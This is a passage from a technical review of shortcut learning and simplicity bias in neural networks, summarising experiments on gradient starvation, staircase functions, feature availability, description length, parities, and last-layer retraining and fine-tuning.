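Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They analysed features that differ in frequency. One appears in every example of a class, while the other appears in only a fraction λ of them but never in the other class. If training stops when the network's confidence in the first feature alone reaches 1 − δ, its confidence in the second feature alone is, under some simplifying assumptions, at most

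1 / (1 + e^(−λ · log((1 − δ)/δ))).

With λ = 0.1, a network that is 99.99% confident about the common feature is at most 72% confident about the rare one, even though the rare one is always reliable.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs, then trained a network on them. The network was 100% accurate on test images altered the same way and 43.2% accurate on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. They attribute this to frequency, since every altered picture has the brightness cue but not every picture shows whiskers. Brightness is also much simpler than whiskers, so the experiment doesn't show whether frequency or simplicity explains the result.

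Under the more general definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j. The paper proves that this happens with two coupled features of unequal strength, in networks so wide that their internal features barely change during training. In its example with two curved clouds of points, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates when no straight line separated the clouds. When a slight shift of the points let a straight line barely separate them, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate alone. Training for longer, dropout and weight decay did not restore the curved boundary.

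If the shrinking gradient is responsible, keeping the scores less extreme should help the network learn the weaker feature. *Gradient Starvation* tests this by penalising the squared logits of a network trained to tell whether a coloured digit is below 5. Because 25% of the labels are wrong, the digit predicts the label 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test data. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test data, and the penalised one scored 68.4%.

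The penalised network had still learned the colour. On images that contained only colour, both networks' predictions followed it, but the penalised network was less confident, so the digit could outweigh the colour when both were present. Two networks can therefore learn the same simple feature but differ in how much priority they give it. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because the researchers chose its settings using the test data. Colour was also the better predictor in training, so a preference for simplicity doesn't fully explain the ordinary network's reliance on it.

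The penalty would not help in the case of A and B. The two features agree on every example, so their weights receive the same gradient apart from the factor of ten in signal strength, and a penalty on the logit doesn't change that factor. The penalty can help only when examples differ in what the features indicate.

Such differences also limit starvation in ordinary training. When the simple feature points to the wrong label, the margin is negative and the slope of the loss stays close to its maximum, so the example continues to supply gradient for the complex feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports that a network trained on coloured digits learned colour first and rapidly, but that the digit later became dominant.

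Qiu and colleagues saw the same reversal with parities. The simple feature delayed learning of the complex one. The delay depended little on how often the simple feature agreed with the label until agreement passed a threshold, after which it grew sharply. This fits the calculation, because higher agreement leaves fewer examples to supply gradient for the complex feature. The network eventually had separate groups of neurons for the two features, and the neurons for the simple feature continued to encode mainly that feature after the complex one became dominant.

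### Steps instead of rivals

Starvation assumes that the features compete to explain the same labels. In a staircase function, the simple features instead help the network find the complex one. Compare two targets, where each x is −1 or +1 at random:

- product: x₁x₂x₃
- staircase: x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

A network has to find these three inputs among many irrelevant ones. Finding only x₁ and x₂ doesn't help it predict the product, which is still equally likely to be −1 or +1. With the staircase, finding each successive input reduces the lowest possible mean squared error.

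| Terms the network has learned | Error on the product | Error on the staircase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| x₁ | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ | 0 | 0 |

The gradients differ in the same way. If a hidden unit has a smooth activation function and small weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ on the three inputs, then for the product of the inputs, the gradient on each weight is roughly proportional to the other two weights multiplied together. The gradient on w₃, for example, is roughly proportional to w₁w₂. If all three weights start near 0.01, w₁w₂ is about 0.0001, so the weights barely change at first.

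For the staircase, x₁ alone is correlated with the target, so w₁ grows immediately. The term x₁x₂ gives w₂ a gradient proportional to w₁, so w₂ grows next. The gradient on w₃ from x₁x₂x₃ is proportional to w₁w₂, which is 0.25 once both weights have reached 0.5, or 2,500 times its starting value. The term x₁x₂x₃ is equally complex in both targets, but it is much easier to learn in the staircase.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, tested a longer version with 30 inputs and terms of up to ten variables. A five-layer ResNet learned the terms from shortest to longest and fit the staircase almost perfectly. With the same settings, it made no progress when the target was only the product of the ten variables.

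In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) don't require the terms to form a single chain, only that they can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable to those before it. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ qualifies, but x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not, because its second term adds two. They prove that, for two-layer networks in a particular training regime, this condition is necessary and, apart from rare exceptions, sufficient for learning from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs d.

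A function's leap is the largest number of new variables that any one term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that training time grows roughly as d^max(leap, 2), where d is the number of inputs, and they prove a version of this for some functions. Training time would then grow as d² for the staircase and d³ for the product, so with 1,000 inputs the product would take about 1,000 times as long, ignoring constants and logarithms.

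The network learns x₁ first, but this doesn't give x₁ priority over the other terms. Suppose the label is the sign of the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. When x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 and x₃ = 1, the three terms are 1, −1 and −1, so a network that has learned the function outputs −1, even though the term it learned first is 1. Over all eight inputs, each term matches the label 75% of the time, so the three have equal influence.

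Many features in natural images probably build on each other in a similar way. When a network learns one such feature before another, the reason may only be that it needs the first to compute the second.

### Changing what the network learns first

Changing the learning order is a stronger test of whether it matters. Training Lampinen's networks on the hard feature first narrowed, but did not close, the gap in how strongly they represented the two features. The gap disappeared when Lampinen counted every activation pattern related to the hard feature's inputs, and not only the feature's final value. Learning order therefore affects how networks represent features. But these networks had a separate output for each feature, so the features never competed to decide a label.

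Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested how early training affects whether a network follows an object or a texture. They laid one of ten artificial textures over each CIFAR-10 photograph and varied how often the texture matched the object's class during early training. With ten classes, a match rate of 10% makes the texture uninformative, so the network has to learn the object first. They then continued training on images in which the texture strongly predicted the label. The table shows how often the networks followed the object and the texture on images where the two conflicted, averaged over a small convolutional network and a ResNet18 with three seeds each.

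| Early match rate | Before further training: object / texture | After 1 epoch: object / texture | After 48 epochs: object / texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% / 6.8% | 4.7% / 82.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 25% | 24.3% / 29.0% | 1.7% / 94.1% | 0% / 100% |
| 50% | 15.4% / 55.8% | 0.6% / 98.1% | 0% / 100% |
| 75% | 8.8% / 74.7% | 0.2% / 99.4% | 0% / 100% |
| 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

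Early exposure had a large effect at first. Even when the texture was wrong on three quarters of the images, 29% of the answers in conflicts followed it. But one more epoch of training removed most of the differences, and none were left after 48 epochs, so learning about the object first did not give it lasting priority.

Gradient starvation may explain this result. A feature can starve a later one of gradient only if it already fits the examples. When the texture became informative, these networks recognised the object in fewer than a third of the conflict images, so the loss was probably still high enough to leave plenty of gradient for the texture. A fairer test would continue the first stage until the networks classified the objects almost perfectly.

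Park and colleagues' experiment with textured handwritten digits, which are much easier to recognise, gives some support to this explanation. After early training with a 25% match rate and one epoch of further training, a small attention-based network still followed the digit in 95.4% of conflicts, compared with 48.0% when the early match rate was 100%. For a small convolutional network, the corresponding figures were 63.3% and 3.2%. Early exposure therefore still mattered after one epoch, though that is a short time to judge whether the effect lasts.

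Making the early photographs less clear did not have the same effect as making the texture less informative. When Park and colleagues degraded the photographs but kept the texture perfectly matched to the class, the networks followed the texture in 98.1% of conflicts even before the further training.

The researchers also fitted simple classifiers to seven fixed representations of the same kind of images, six of them from pretrained networks. When the texture was uninformative during fitting, the classifiers followed the object in 56.9% of conflicts and the texture in 4.9%. When the texture always matched, they followed the object in 11.4% and the texture in 85.5%. The pretrained networks had the same weights and training history in both cases, so the order in which they had learned their features can't explain the difference.

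## When a complex feature takes priority

The last experiment by Park and colleagues shows that making the simple feature less predictive can reverse the priority order. The reduction needed varies a good deal with the amount of data and the kind of network.

### Predictive power against availability

Hermann and colleagues built artificial tasks in which they could set a feature's predictive power and its availability independently. Each example starts from two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. Each number is drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The feature's sign matches the label with probability Φ(μ), the share of a standard bell curve below μ. A μ of 1.28 gives 90% predictive power, and a μ of 1.04 gives 85%.

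Hermann and colleagues multiply each of these two numbers by an amplification factor and place the result along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space. The network's input is the sum of the two vectors.

The core feature and the shortcut have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. If the core feature alone is right 90% of the time and the shortcut alone 85%, the optimal rule gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. That rule is right 90.7% of the time, so using the shortcut as well adds less than one percentage point of accuracy.

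To measure reliance, the researchers ran each trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features and compared how closely its answers followed the sign of each. The score runs from −1 for a network that uses only the core feature to +1 for one that uses only the shortcut. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's score.

The main network had eight layers of 128 units and learned from 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictive power of 90%, it favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, it favoured the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive, with a shortcut bias of 0.53 in one such case. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, was enough to produce it. Nesting the core feature more deeply also made networks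 favour the shortcut.

Hermann and colleagues also analysed a network with one hidden layer that is so wide that its internal features barely change during training. They asked how much the learned function changes when one feature becomes slightly more amplified. For two features with amplifications a₁ and a₂, the ReLU network is more sensitive to feature 1 if

a₁²μ₁² > a₂²μ₂²,

that is, if feature 1 has the larger product of amplification and μ. This gives a rough exchange rate between availability and predictive power. If the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 70%, the shortcut has more influence once its amplification is over 2.4 times as large. If the shortcut is right only 60% of the time, it needs 5.1 times the amplification. Below these ratios, the less available core feature has more influence.

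The theory predicts the direction of the difference between the two sensitivities but gives no useful estimate of its size. It assumes that features vary little within each class and replaces the exact formula for ReLU networks with a quadratic approximation. The difference then appears only in the ninth derivative. A linear network is "unbiased" only in the narrow sense that its two sensitivities are always equal. In its formula, each feature's weight still grows with the square of that feature's amplification.

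Availability also mattered in more natural pictures. The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on images where the kind of bird matched the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the birds, blanking out parts of the background or removing its colour raised that accuracy, even though the background still matched the label just as often. Changing the images in these ways can therefore make a network rely more on the bird, the more complex feature, without changing the labels.

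### The cost of a rule and the cost of its errors

In Marty and colleagues' description-length account, the amount of data also matters, because the length of a rule is fixed while the length needed to encode its errors grows with the number of examples.

Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to write down and gets 10% of the labels wrong, while a complex rule takes 2,000 bits and is always right. Someone who has only the simple rule also needs to know which examples are exceptions. The cheapest code for this uses an average of

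−0.1 · log₂(0.1) − 0.9 · log₂(0.9) ≈ 0.469 bits

per example. With N examples, the simple rule costs 100 + 0.469N bits in total and the complex rule costs 2,000. The two are equal at N = 1,900/0.469, or about 4,050 examples.

| Training examples | Simple rule, total bits | Complex rule, total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 2,000 |
| 4,000 | 1,976 | 2,000 |
| 5,000 | 2,445 | 2,000 |
| 20,000 | 9,480 | 2,000 |

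The switching point depends strongly on the simple rule's error rate. It falls to about 2,600 examples when the simple rule is wrong 20% of the time and rises to about 23,500 when it is wrong 1% of the time. Noise in the labels also delays the switch. If the simple rule is wrong 10% of the time and the complex rule 5%, the complex rule saves only 0.183 bits per example, and the switch comes at about 10,400 examples.

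The same arithmetic may explain why the networks of Shah and colleagues stayed with a linear feature that could give only 95% accuracy. That feature was uninformative on a tenth of the examples, and its value showed which ones. Encoding the label of each of these examples takes one bit, which averages 0.1 bits per example over the whole dataset. With the rule lengths above, the switch to the complex feature would not come until 19,000 examples.

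### Predicted and observed switches

Marty and colleagues tested the account by training networks to tell coloured handwritten digits below 5 from the rest. In one version, the digit always gave the right label and the colour matched the label 75% of the time. Networks relied on the colour when trained on few examples and on the digit when trained on more.

In another version, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, which lowered the digit's predictive power to 85%. The colour had opposite meanings in two halves of the data, so it was useless alone. But each image also had a watermark, a pattern in its last column of pixels, that showed which half it came from. A network that had memorised 50 patterns for each half could use the watermark and colour together to predict every label. Networks relied on the digit when trained on a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermark and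 colour when trained on more.

Adding data shifted the network's reliance from the digit to the watermark. But the watermark is an arbitrary mark of where an image came from and would be useless on images from a new source. A network that relies less on a simple feature has not necessarily learned the one its designers wanted.

To predict the switching points, Marty and colleagues trained separate networks on data in which only one feature was informative and estimated each rule's length from how quickly the networks learned. They compared these predictions with the dataset size at which shuffling one feature began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the other. Across all the versions they tried, the predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.976. Networks switched away from the colour earlier when the colour was noisier, and switched to the watermark later when there were more patterns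 to memorise (one of the paper's captions mistakenly reverses this second result).

This is good evidence that how hard a feature is to learn on its own predicts how it will do in competition with another. It is weaker evidence that networks minimise description length, because the estimated lengths come from learning curves of the same kind of network. The account also predicts an abrupt switch between features, but real networks switched gradually and used both for a while. All of these networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units.

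Gong and Fu report in *Unraveling the Complexities of Simplicity Bias* that enlarging the training set helped less than balancing the modes of the data, distorting the simple features or searching for good starting weights. Description length could account for some of this. Distorting a simple feature makes its rule longer or less accurate, and good starting weights might make the complex rule easier to learn, as Marty and colleagues suggest pretraining does. More data helps only to the extent that the complex rule makes fewer errors than the simple one.

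### The same false cues in deeper networks

In Wolnitza and Dellen's dots-and-symbols experiment, misleading dots on 23% of the images were enough to make a network with one hidden layer use the symbols. They repeated the experiment with deeper networks. The table shows accuracy for networks with 100 units per layer, all trained on the same kind of data with misleading dots.

| Hidden layers | Symbols only | Dots only | Both, 23% of dots misleading |
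|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 77.4% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 67.7% | 86.1% |
| 3 | 81.8% | 66.5% | 83.1% |
| 10 | 33.0% | 93.4% | 73.9% |

The ten-layer networks did not use the symbols at all, even though the symbols alone would have given the right answer on every image. They could learn the symbols, since ten-layer networks trained on symbols alone reached 99%. False dots therefore reversed the order in shallow networks but not in deep ones, although the number of images and the error rate were the same.

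This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that depth increases the bias towards available features, but the trend isn't steady, since accuracy on dots alone fell between one and three layers. Width mattered too. Networks with two layers of 500 units scored 93.0% on symbols alone, compared with 59.0% for two layers of 10 units. Wolnitza and Dellen used early stopping, so the deepest networks may have finished training before making much progress on the symbols.

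### Parities, data and training time

Paren used parity features to compare a multilayer perceptron with a Transformer. The perceptron has three layers and receives all the bits at once, while the Transformer has three blocks and receives them as a sequence.

The first experiments used only one feature, which always predicted the label correctly. With 10,000 training steps, the perceptron reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The Transformer also learned 16-bit parities from 8,000 examples, but its accuracy fell when Paren gave it more examples. The table shows its accuracy on an 18-bit parity, first with 10,000 steps for every number of examples, then with steps proportional to the number of examples.

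| Training examples | Fixed steps: training / test | Proportional steps: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

With 2,400 examples and the fixed number of steps, the Transformer memorised the examples without finding the rule. With 80,000, it could not fit even the training examples in the time available. Ten times as many steps solved the problem. (The two settings are identical at 8,000 examples, so the gap between 75.7% and 70.5% gives an idea of how much the results vary between runs.)

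More varied data slowed the Transformer's learning even when it trained for proportionally more steps. On a 22-bit parity, training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples and 77.1% with 240,000, although test accuracy rose from 59.7% to 70.2%. With 80,000 examples and a fixed number of steps, training on a tenth of the data for most of the run and adding the rest at the end helped.

The description-length formula includes the number of examples but not the number of training steps. Paren's results show that this omission matters for the priority order, because a network can have enough data to make the complex rule the better choice and still not find it before training stops.

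Paren then put two features in competition. One had 8 bits and was right 85% of the time. The other had 6 to 12 bits and was right 50% to 100% of the time. The weaker feature was wrong wherever the stronger one was, so a network could gain nothing by combining them. With at least 80,000 examples, both networks always learned to use the more predictive feature, even when it was longer. The Transformer needed proportionally more steps. With a fixed number of steps, it eventually failed to learn either feature as the dataset grew.

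Adding more simple features made the task much harder. In the test with five weak features and one strong one, Paren also trained both networks for 100,000 steps on examples that never repeated. The perceptron used the strong feature more successfully than it had with 8,000 examples, but the Transformer often did worse. Paren's explanation is that the Transformer strongly prefers simple functions, so it has little to learn when no simple function predicts well and it can't memorise the examples.

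Another dataset contained five features of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 bits, with predictive powers of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. No network came close to 100% accuracy. A small Transformer trained on 8,000 examples reached about 78%, far better than any perceptron trained on that few, but perceptrons did better on the larger datasets. In tests with single noisy features, the Transformer also handled errors better and long parities worse, and adding data widened both differences.

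The comparison is between two particular set-ups that differed in more than architecture. The Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, a lower learning rate, and weight decay and dropout that the perceptron lacked. Paren chose the sizes so that neither network would always succeed or always fail. A shortage of parameters is unlikely to explain the Transformer's trouble with long parities. The smallest perceptron, with about 2,000 parameters, learned 18-bit parities from fresh examples, while a Transformer with about 40,000 struggled with 8 bits.

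### When noise makes the simple rule the better one

The Transformer's tolerance of noise may be specific to parities. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running memory. They computed each label from a clean string of bits, then flipped each bit with some probability before showing the string to the network. They wanted to know whether the network would learn the rule that holds for clean strings.

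Transformers did well on majorities, where the label is the more common value among a few chosen bits. The researchers trained 300 Transformers and 300 LSTMs with varied settings. With moderate noise, the median Transformer beat the best LSTM. Transformers also succeeded more often than LSTMs on the parity of four bits out of 20.

But parities, and majorities of an odd number of bits, have a special property. Applying the true rule to the noisy bits is also the best way to predict the label. If each of k bits flips with probability p, the parity of the noisy bits is right with probability

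½ · (1 + (1 − 2p)^k),

which is above one half for any p below one half. With four bits and 10% noise, it is 70%, and no other rule does better.

Most rules lack this property. Suppose the label is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, which is true of one string in eight, and each bit flips with probability 0.25. When all three noisy bits are 1, the chance that the clean bits were too is 0.75³, or 42%. Always predicting 0 is therefore best, and is right 87.5% of the time, while the true rule applied to the noisy bits is right 85.5% of the time. A learner that minimises its errors on these data ends up predicting 0 for every input, and more data would not change that.

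Peters and colleagues measure a rule's complexity by its sensitivity, which is the sum, over all the bits, of the probability that flipping only that bit changes the output. The three-bit rule has a sensitivity of 0.75, since each bit matters only when the other two are 1, and the constant rule has a sensitivity of 0. They prove that, for random functions of many bits, the best rule for noisy inputs is on average less sensitive than the true rule.

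Transformers trained on 3,200 random functions, each depending on a few of ten bits, came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but usually failed on clean ones. They learned the true function only when it was almost the same as the best rule for noisy inputs. A perfectly unbiased learner would have failed in much the same way, so this result alone isn't evidence of simplicity bias.

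To isolate the bias, Peters and colleagues built a "trap", a function for which a much less sensitive rule predicts the noisy data about as well as the function itself does. Transformers moved towards the less sensitive rule. LSTMs also failed, but by memorising the training examples. Transformers could learn the true function when the researchers added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, but only if the term had about the right strength. The term did not help with the majority function over four of 30 bits at 32% noise, where the simpler rule was clearly more accurate on the noisy data.

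These failures occur only with a lot of noise. At flip rates below about 10%, the best rule for noisy inputs was usually the true one. The type of noise also matters. Paren's errors make a parity less reliable, but the parity remains the best use of its bits, so enough data can still favour it. Noise that garbles the inputs of other complex rules can remove the advantage that would have given them priority.

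### Changing the activation function

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues changed the activation function instead of adding a reward for sensitivity to the loss. They defined the function by about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines, which allows bumps and sharp turns that standard functions don't have.

One experiment used images that joined a digit and a photograph, with ten classes and both halves predicting the label. An ordinary ReLU network relied only on the digit. When only the photograph was informative, the network's accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

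Teney and colleagues searched for a better curve by repeatedly training new networks on the ambiguous images, keeping the curve fixed during each run. After each run, they adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on validation images where only the photograph predicted the label. A network trained from the start with the finished curve relied much more on the photograph. Shah and colleagues had found that switching between standard activation functions did not weaken the preference for the simplest feature, so the curve's unusual shape seems to matter.

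If training went on long enough, the network went back to relying mainly on the digit. Its accuracy on photographs also stayed below that of a network trained on images where only the photograph was informative. Teney and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias reflects the match between architecture and data and is not an inevitable effect of gradient descent. The return to the digit shows that the length of training also matters.

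The method also needs images that separate the two features, because the validation set determines which one the curve should favour. The method therefore doesn't show that a network with a weaker simplicity bias would find the photograph unaided. On ordinary image classification, the researchers found that new curves helped little. A search that started from ReLU ended close to GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU already in wide use.

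### Claims that need a dataset size and a network

Two results seem to contradict each other. Hermann and Lampinen's networks relied on an easy feature that was right 80% of the time rather than a hard one that was right 90%, while Paren's relied on the more predictive feature even when it was harder. The first result comes from 256 examples and the second from at least 80,000. The amount of data may not fully explain the conflict, because the features and the pattern of errors also differ. Neither result supports a general rule about which feature a network will rely on.

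The same caution applies to the 95% linear feature, which kept its priority in networks with one or two hidden layers. Du's role swap doesn't resolve this question, because the digit and the photograph predicted the coarse split equally well. Paren's ranking of the two architectures holds for parities at the sizes and training times tested.

Under the description-length account, more data should not change which feature a network relies on when both features are always right. The interventions that did shift reliance in such cases changed how available a feature was or how the network processed its inputs.

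## Retraining a network to use the other feature

Those interventions act on a network while it trains from random weights. A network that already classifies by the digit might need only a small adjustment near the output if its activations still contain the class of the photograph. Otherwise, its earlier layers have to learn to recognise the photograph first.

### Retraining only the last layer

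The last layer of a classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested how much these weights alone can change. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way on data where the simple feature predicts the label.
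2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Collect a small set of images in which every combination of label and simple feature is equally common, so that the simple feature no longer helps.
4. Run these images through the frozen layers and record the activations.
5. Fit a new last layer to the activations by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

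They repeat the last step on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

In Waterbirds, the smallest of the four combinations of bird and background has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination the network handles worst, from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy on the original mix of images fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, since the background no longer helped. On celebrity photographs, where gender was a misleading cue to hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

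The frozen layers learned nothing new, so they must already have represented the birds. In another test, a network trained only on images whose background matched the bird got only 38.4% right in its worst group, but 94% when the researchers replaced the scenery with plain grey. The logits for a Waterbirds image were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests that the network adds the two features and that the background often outweighs the bird.

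These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned to recognise birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from random weights on stacked images. The top half showed a zero or a one, and the bottom half showed another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck. When the top digit always matched the label, every network scored 0% in its worst group. A new last layer could still classify the bottom digit or the clothing accurately, but not the cars and trucks. When the top digit matched only 99% or 95% of the time, retraining the last layer worked well for the cars and trucks too.

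The benefit of retraining the last layer depends heavily on which images are used. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no improvement from retraining when the combinations were as unbalanced as in the original training data. Better balance explained most of the gains, although they had expected some benefit just from using images the network had not seen before.

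Last-layer retraining had less effect on the preference for texture over shape. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in random styles. This raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. A network trained on the repainted images from the start had a shape bias of 81.4%.

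### Half of the gap on digits and photographs

Du applied the method to the network trained on MNIST-CIFAR, where the digit narrows four labels to two and the photograph determines which is correct. Du retrained its last layer on images from the target distribution, in which digits and photographs occur in all combinations. The table compares the network before and after retraining with one trained on photographs alone. The last column shows the share of correct vehicle-or-animal answers that also have the right label.

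| Network | Four labels | Vehicle or animal | Right label, given the right category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 49.24% | 96.83% | 50.9% |
| Last layer retrained | 68.12% | 97.55% | 69.8% |
| Photographs alone | 87.75% | 98.30% | 89.3% |

Retraining closed 49% of the gap in accuracy on the four labels. The network had always needed the photograph to tell vehicles from animals, and even before retraining it did this almost as well as the comparison network. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from telling automobiles from trucks and cats from dogs. The network didn't need the photograph for these distinctions in training because it could use the digit.

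Du suggests that the network may have lost information about the photograph in its intermediate layers. Kirichenko and colleagues' results with stacked images also suggest this, since retraining failed there for the same pairing of digits with photographs, and only when the digit always matched. Training may have erased information that the random starting weights preserved, or the network may never have computed the difference between a car and a truck. Retraining the last layer of checkpoints from throughout training, including the untrained network, would help distinguish these possibilities. If accuracy started above 68% and then fell, training destroyed useful information.

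The information might also be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. In that case, a small nonlinear classifier trained on the same activations would do better than the new last layer. If that classifier did no better, but a linear probe on an earlier layer did, the later layers probably discarded the information.

A third possibility is that the new last layer was trained on too few images or with too strong a penalty on its weights. Accuracy would then keep rising with more images or a weaker penalty. Sorting the remaining errors by digit would also help. If they are equally common with familiar and unfamiliar pairings, the new layer has stopped using the digit but can't classify the photographs well. If most occur with unfamiliar pairings, the digit still influences the answer.

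*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* measures how much of the error caused by a misleading cue comes from the last layer. The researchers train a network on images with the cue and, in parallel, train a separate last layer on top of the same earlier layers using images where the cue is uninformative. In one experiment, the cue was a digit blended into the corner of a CIFAR-10 photograph. A ResNet-18 trained with the cue misclassified 25.3% of clean test images, compared with 4.3% for one trained without it. Using the separate last layer removed 76% of the difference, leaving an error rate of about 9%. Across three datasets and four architectures, the last layer accounted for 67–88% of the difference.

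These figures are higher than Du's 49%, but the conditions were easier. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and the cue was not perfectly reliable, because about one image in 128 kept a randomly chosen cue. Du's network started from random weights, and its training data contained no mismatched digits. A network that relies on a simple feature can therefore still represent the complex one well, but it is less likely to do so if the simple feature always predicts the label.

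### Paths between two solutions

Retraining the whole network can teach the earlier layers to recognise the photograph, since the input still contains all the pixels. It is harder to determine whether the network then stops using the digit. Lubana and colleagues study this by examining the paths between different settings of the weights.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two sets of weights that both fit the training data, and let L be the loss. A path between them is a continuous series of weight settings γ(t), with t running from 0 at θ₁ to 1 at θ₂. The two solutions are mode connected along the path if it has no barrier, which means that at every point

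L(γ(t)) ≤ (1 − t)·L(θ₁) + t·L(θ₂).

The simplest path is a straight line, γ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂. A quadratic path bends towards a third set of weights, which the researchers choose so that the loss stays low. Before testing the straight line, they reorder one network's hidden units to match the other's as closely as possible, because two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order.

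Lubana and colleagues added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, whose position indicated the class. A ResNet-18 trained with the boxes relied on them, while one trained without them relied on the objects. Quadratic paths connected the two networks without a loss barrier, but straight lines did not, even after one network's neurons were reordered to match the other's. Scimeca and colleagues found a similar curved path between solutions based on colour and orientation.

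Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must use different features if no straight low-loss path connects them. But such a path can also connect two networks that use different features. For example, if the model is a single weighted sum, the point halfway between "A alone" and "B alone" is (A + B)/2, which still gets every matched example right. Lubana and colleagues note this exception and expect it mainly when the two features are about equally complex.

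This matters for fine-tuning (continued training of an existing network), because fine-tuning often ends at weights that a straight low-loss path connects to the starting ones. In the box experiments, networks fine-tuned on images without boxes at small or medium learning rates usually stayed connected by such a path and still responded to the boxes. A large learning rate removed the reliance on boxes, but Lubana and colleagues warn that it is likely to distort the network's other learned features. The network may then need about as much data as a new one.

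Surprisingly, fine-tuning changed the network more easily when the box had matched the class in every training image. Such a network had ignored the objects completely, so it could not classify images without boxes and had to change considerably.

### Removing the old cue or making it unreliable

One reason fine-tuning can leave the old cue in place is that images without the cue don't reduce the network's weight on it. Suppose a network computes the score 3A + B, where A is the old cue, B is the feature it should use, and each is −1 or +1. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on A's weight is proportional to A, so if A is set to zero in the retraining data, its weight stays at 3. Only B's weight grows, and it has to exceed 3 before B determines the output when the two features disagree. But the network is 100% accurate on the retraining data from the first step.

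If A instead takes random values, it often points to the wrong label, and the gradient lowers its weight. An exact calculation for this simple model gives the time until B takes priority as 2.9 units of training time with A randomised and 19.4 with A removed. With continued training, A's weight falls towards zero if A is randomised but stays at 3 if A is removed.

Lubana and colleagues' results fit this explanation. One of their datasets has ten classes and joins CIFAR-10 photographs to pictures of clothing. In the version shown here, the clothing matched the class in 80% of the original training images. The researchers then retrained the networks on 2,500 images without clothing. The first three columns show accuracy on the photograph's class, and the last shows how often the network's answer matched the clothing when the photograph was random.

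| Method | No clothing | Matching clothing | Random clothing | Follows clothing, photograph random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 74.1% | 95.7% | 41.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 73.2% | 96.4% | 30.8% | 67.7% |
| Last layer only | 70.8% | 84.8% | 33.1% | 46.6% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.8% | 69.7% | 65.9% | 11.9% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network could classify photographs without clothing, but it still usually relied on clothing when it was present. Retraining only the last layer also worked poorly, because the retraining images contained no clothing and the new layer could not learn which activations to ignore. This doesn't contradict Kirichenko and colleagues, who retrained on images where the cue to be ignored was present but uninformative.

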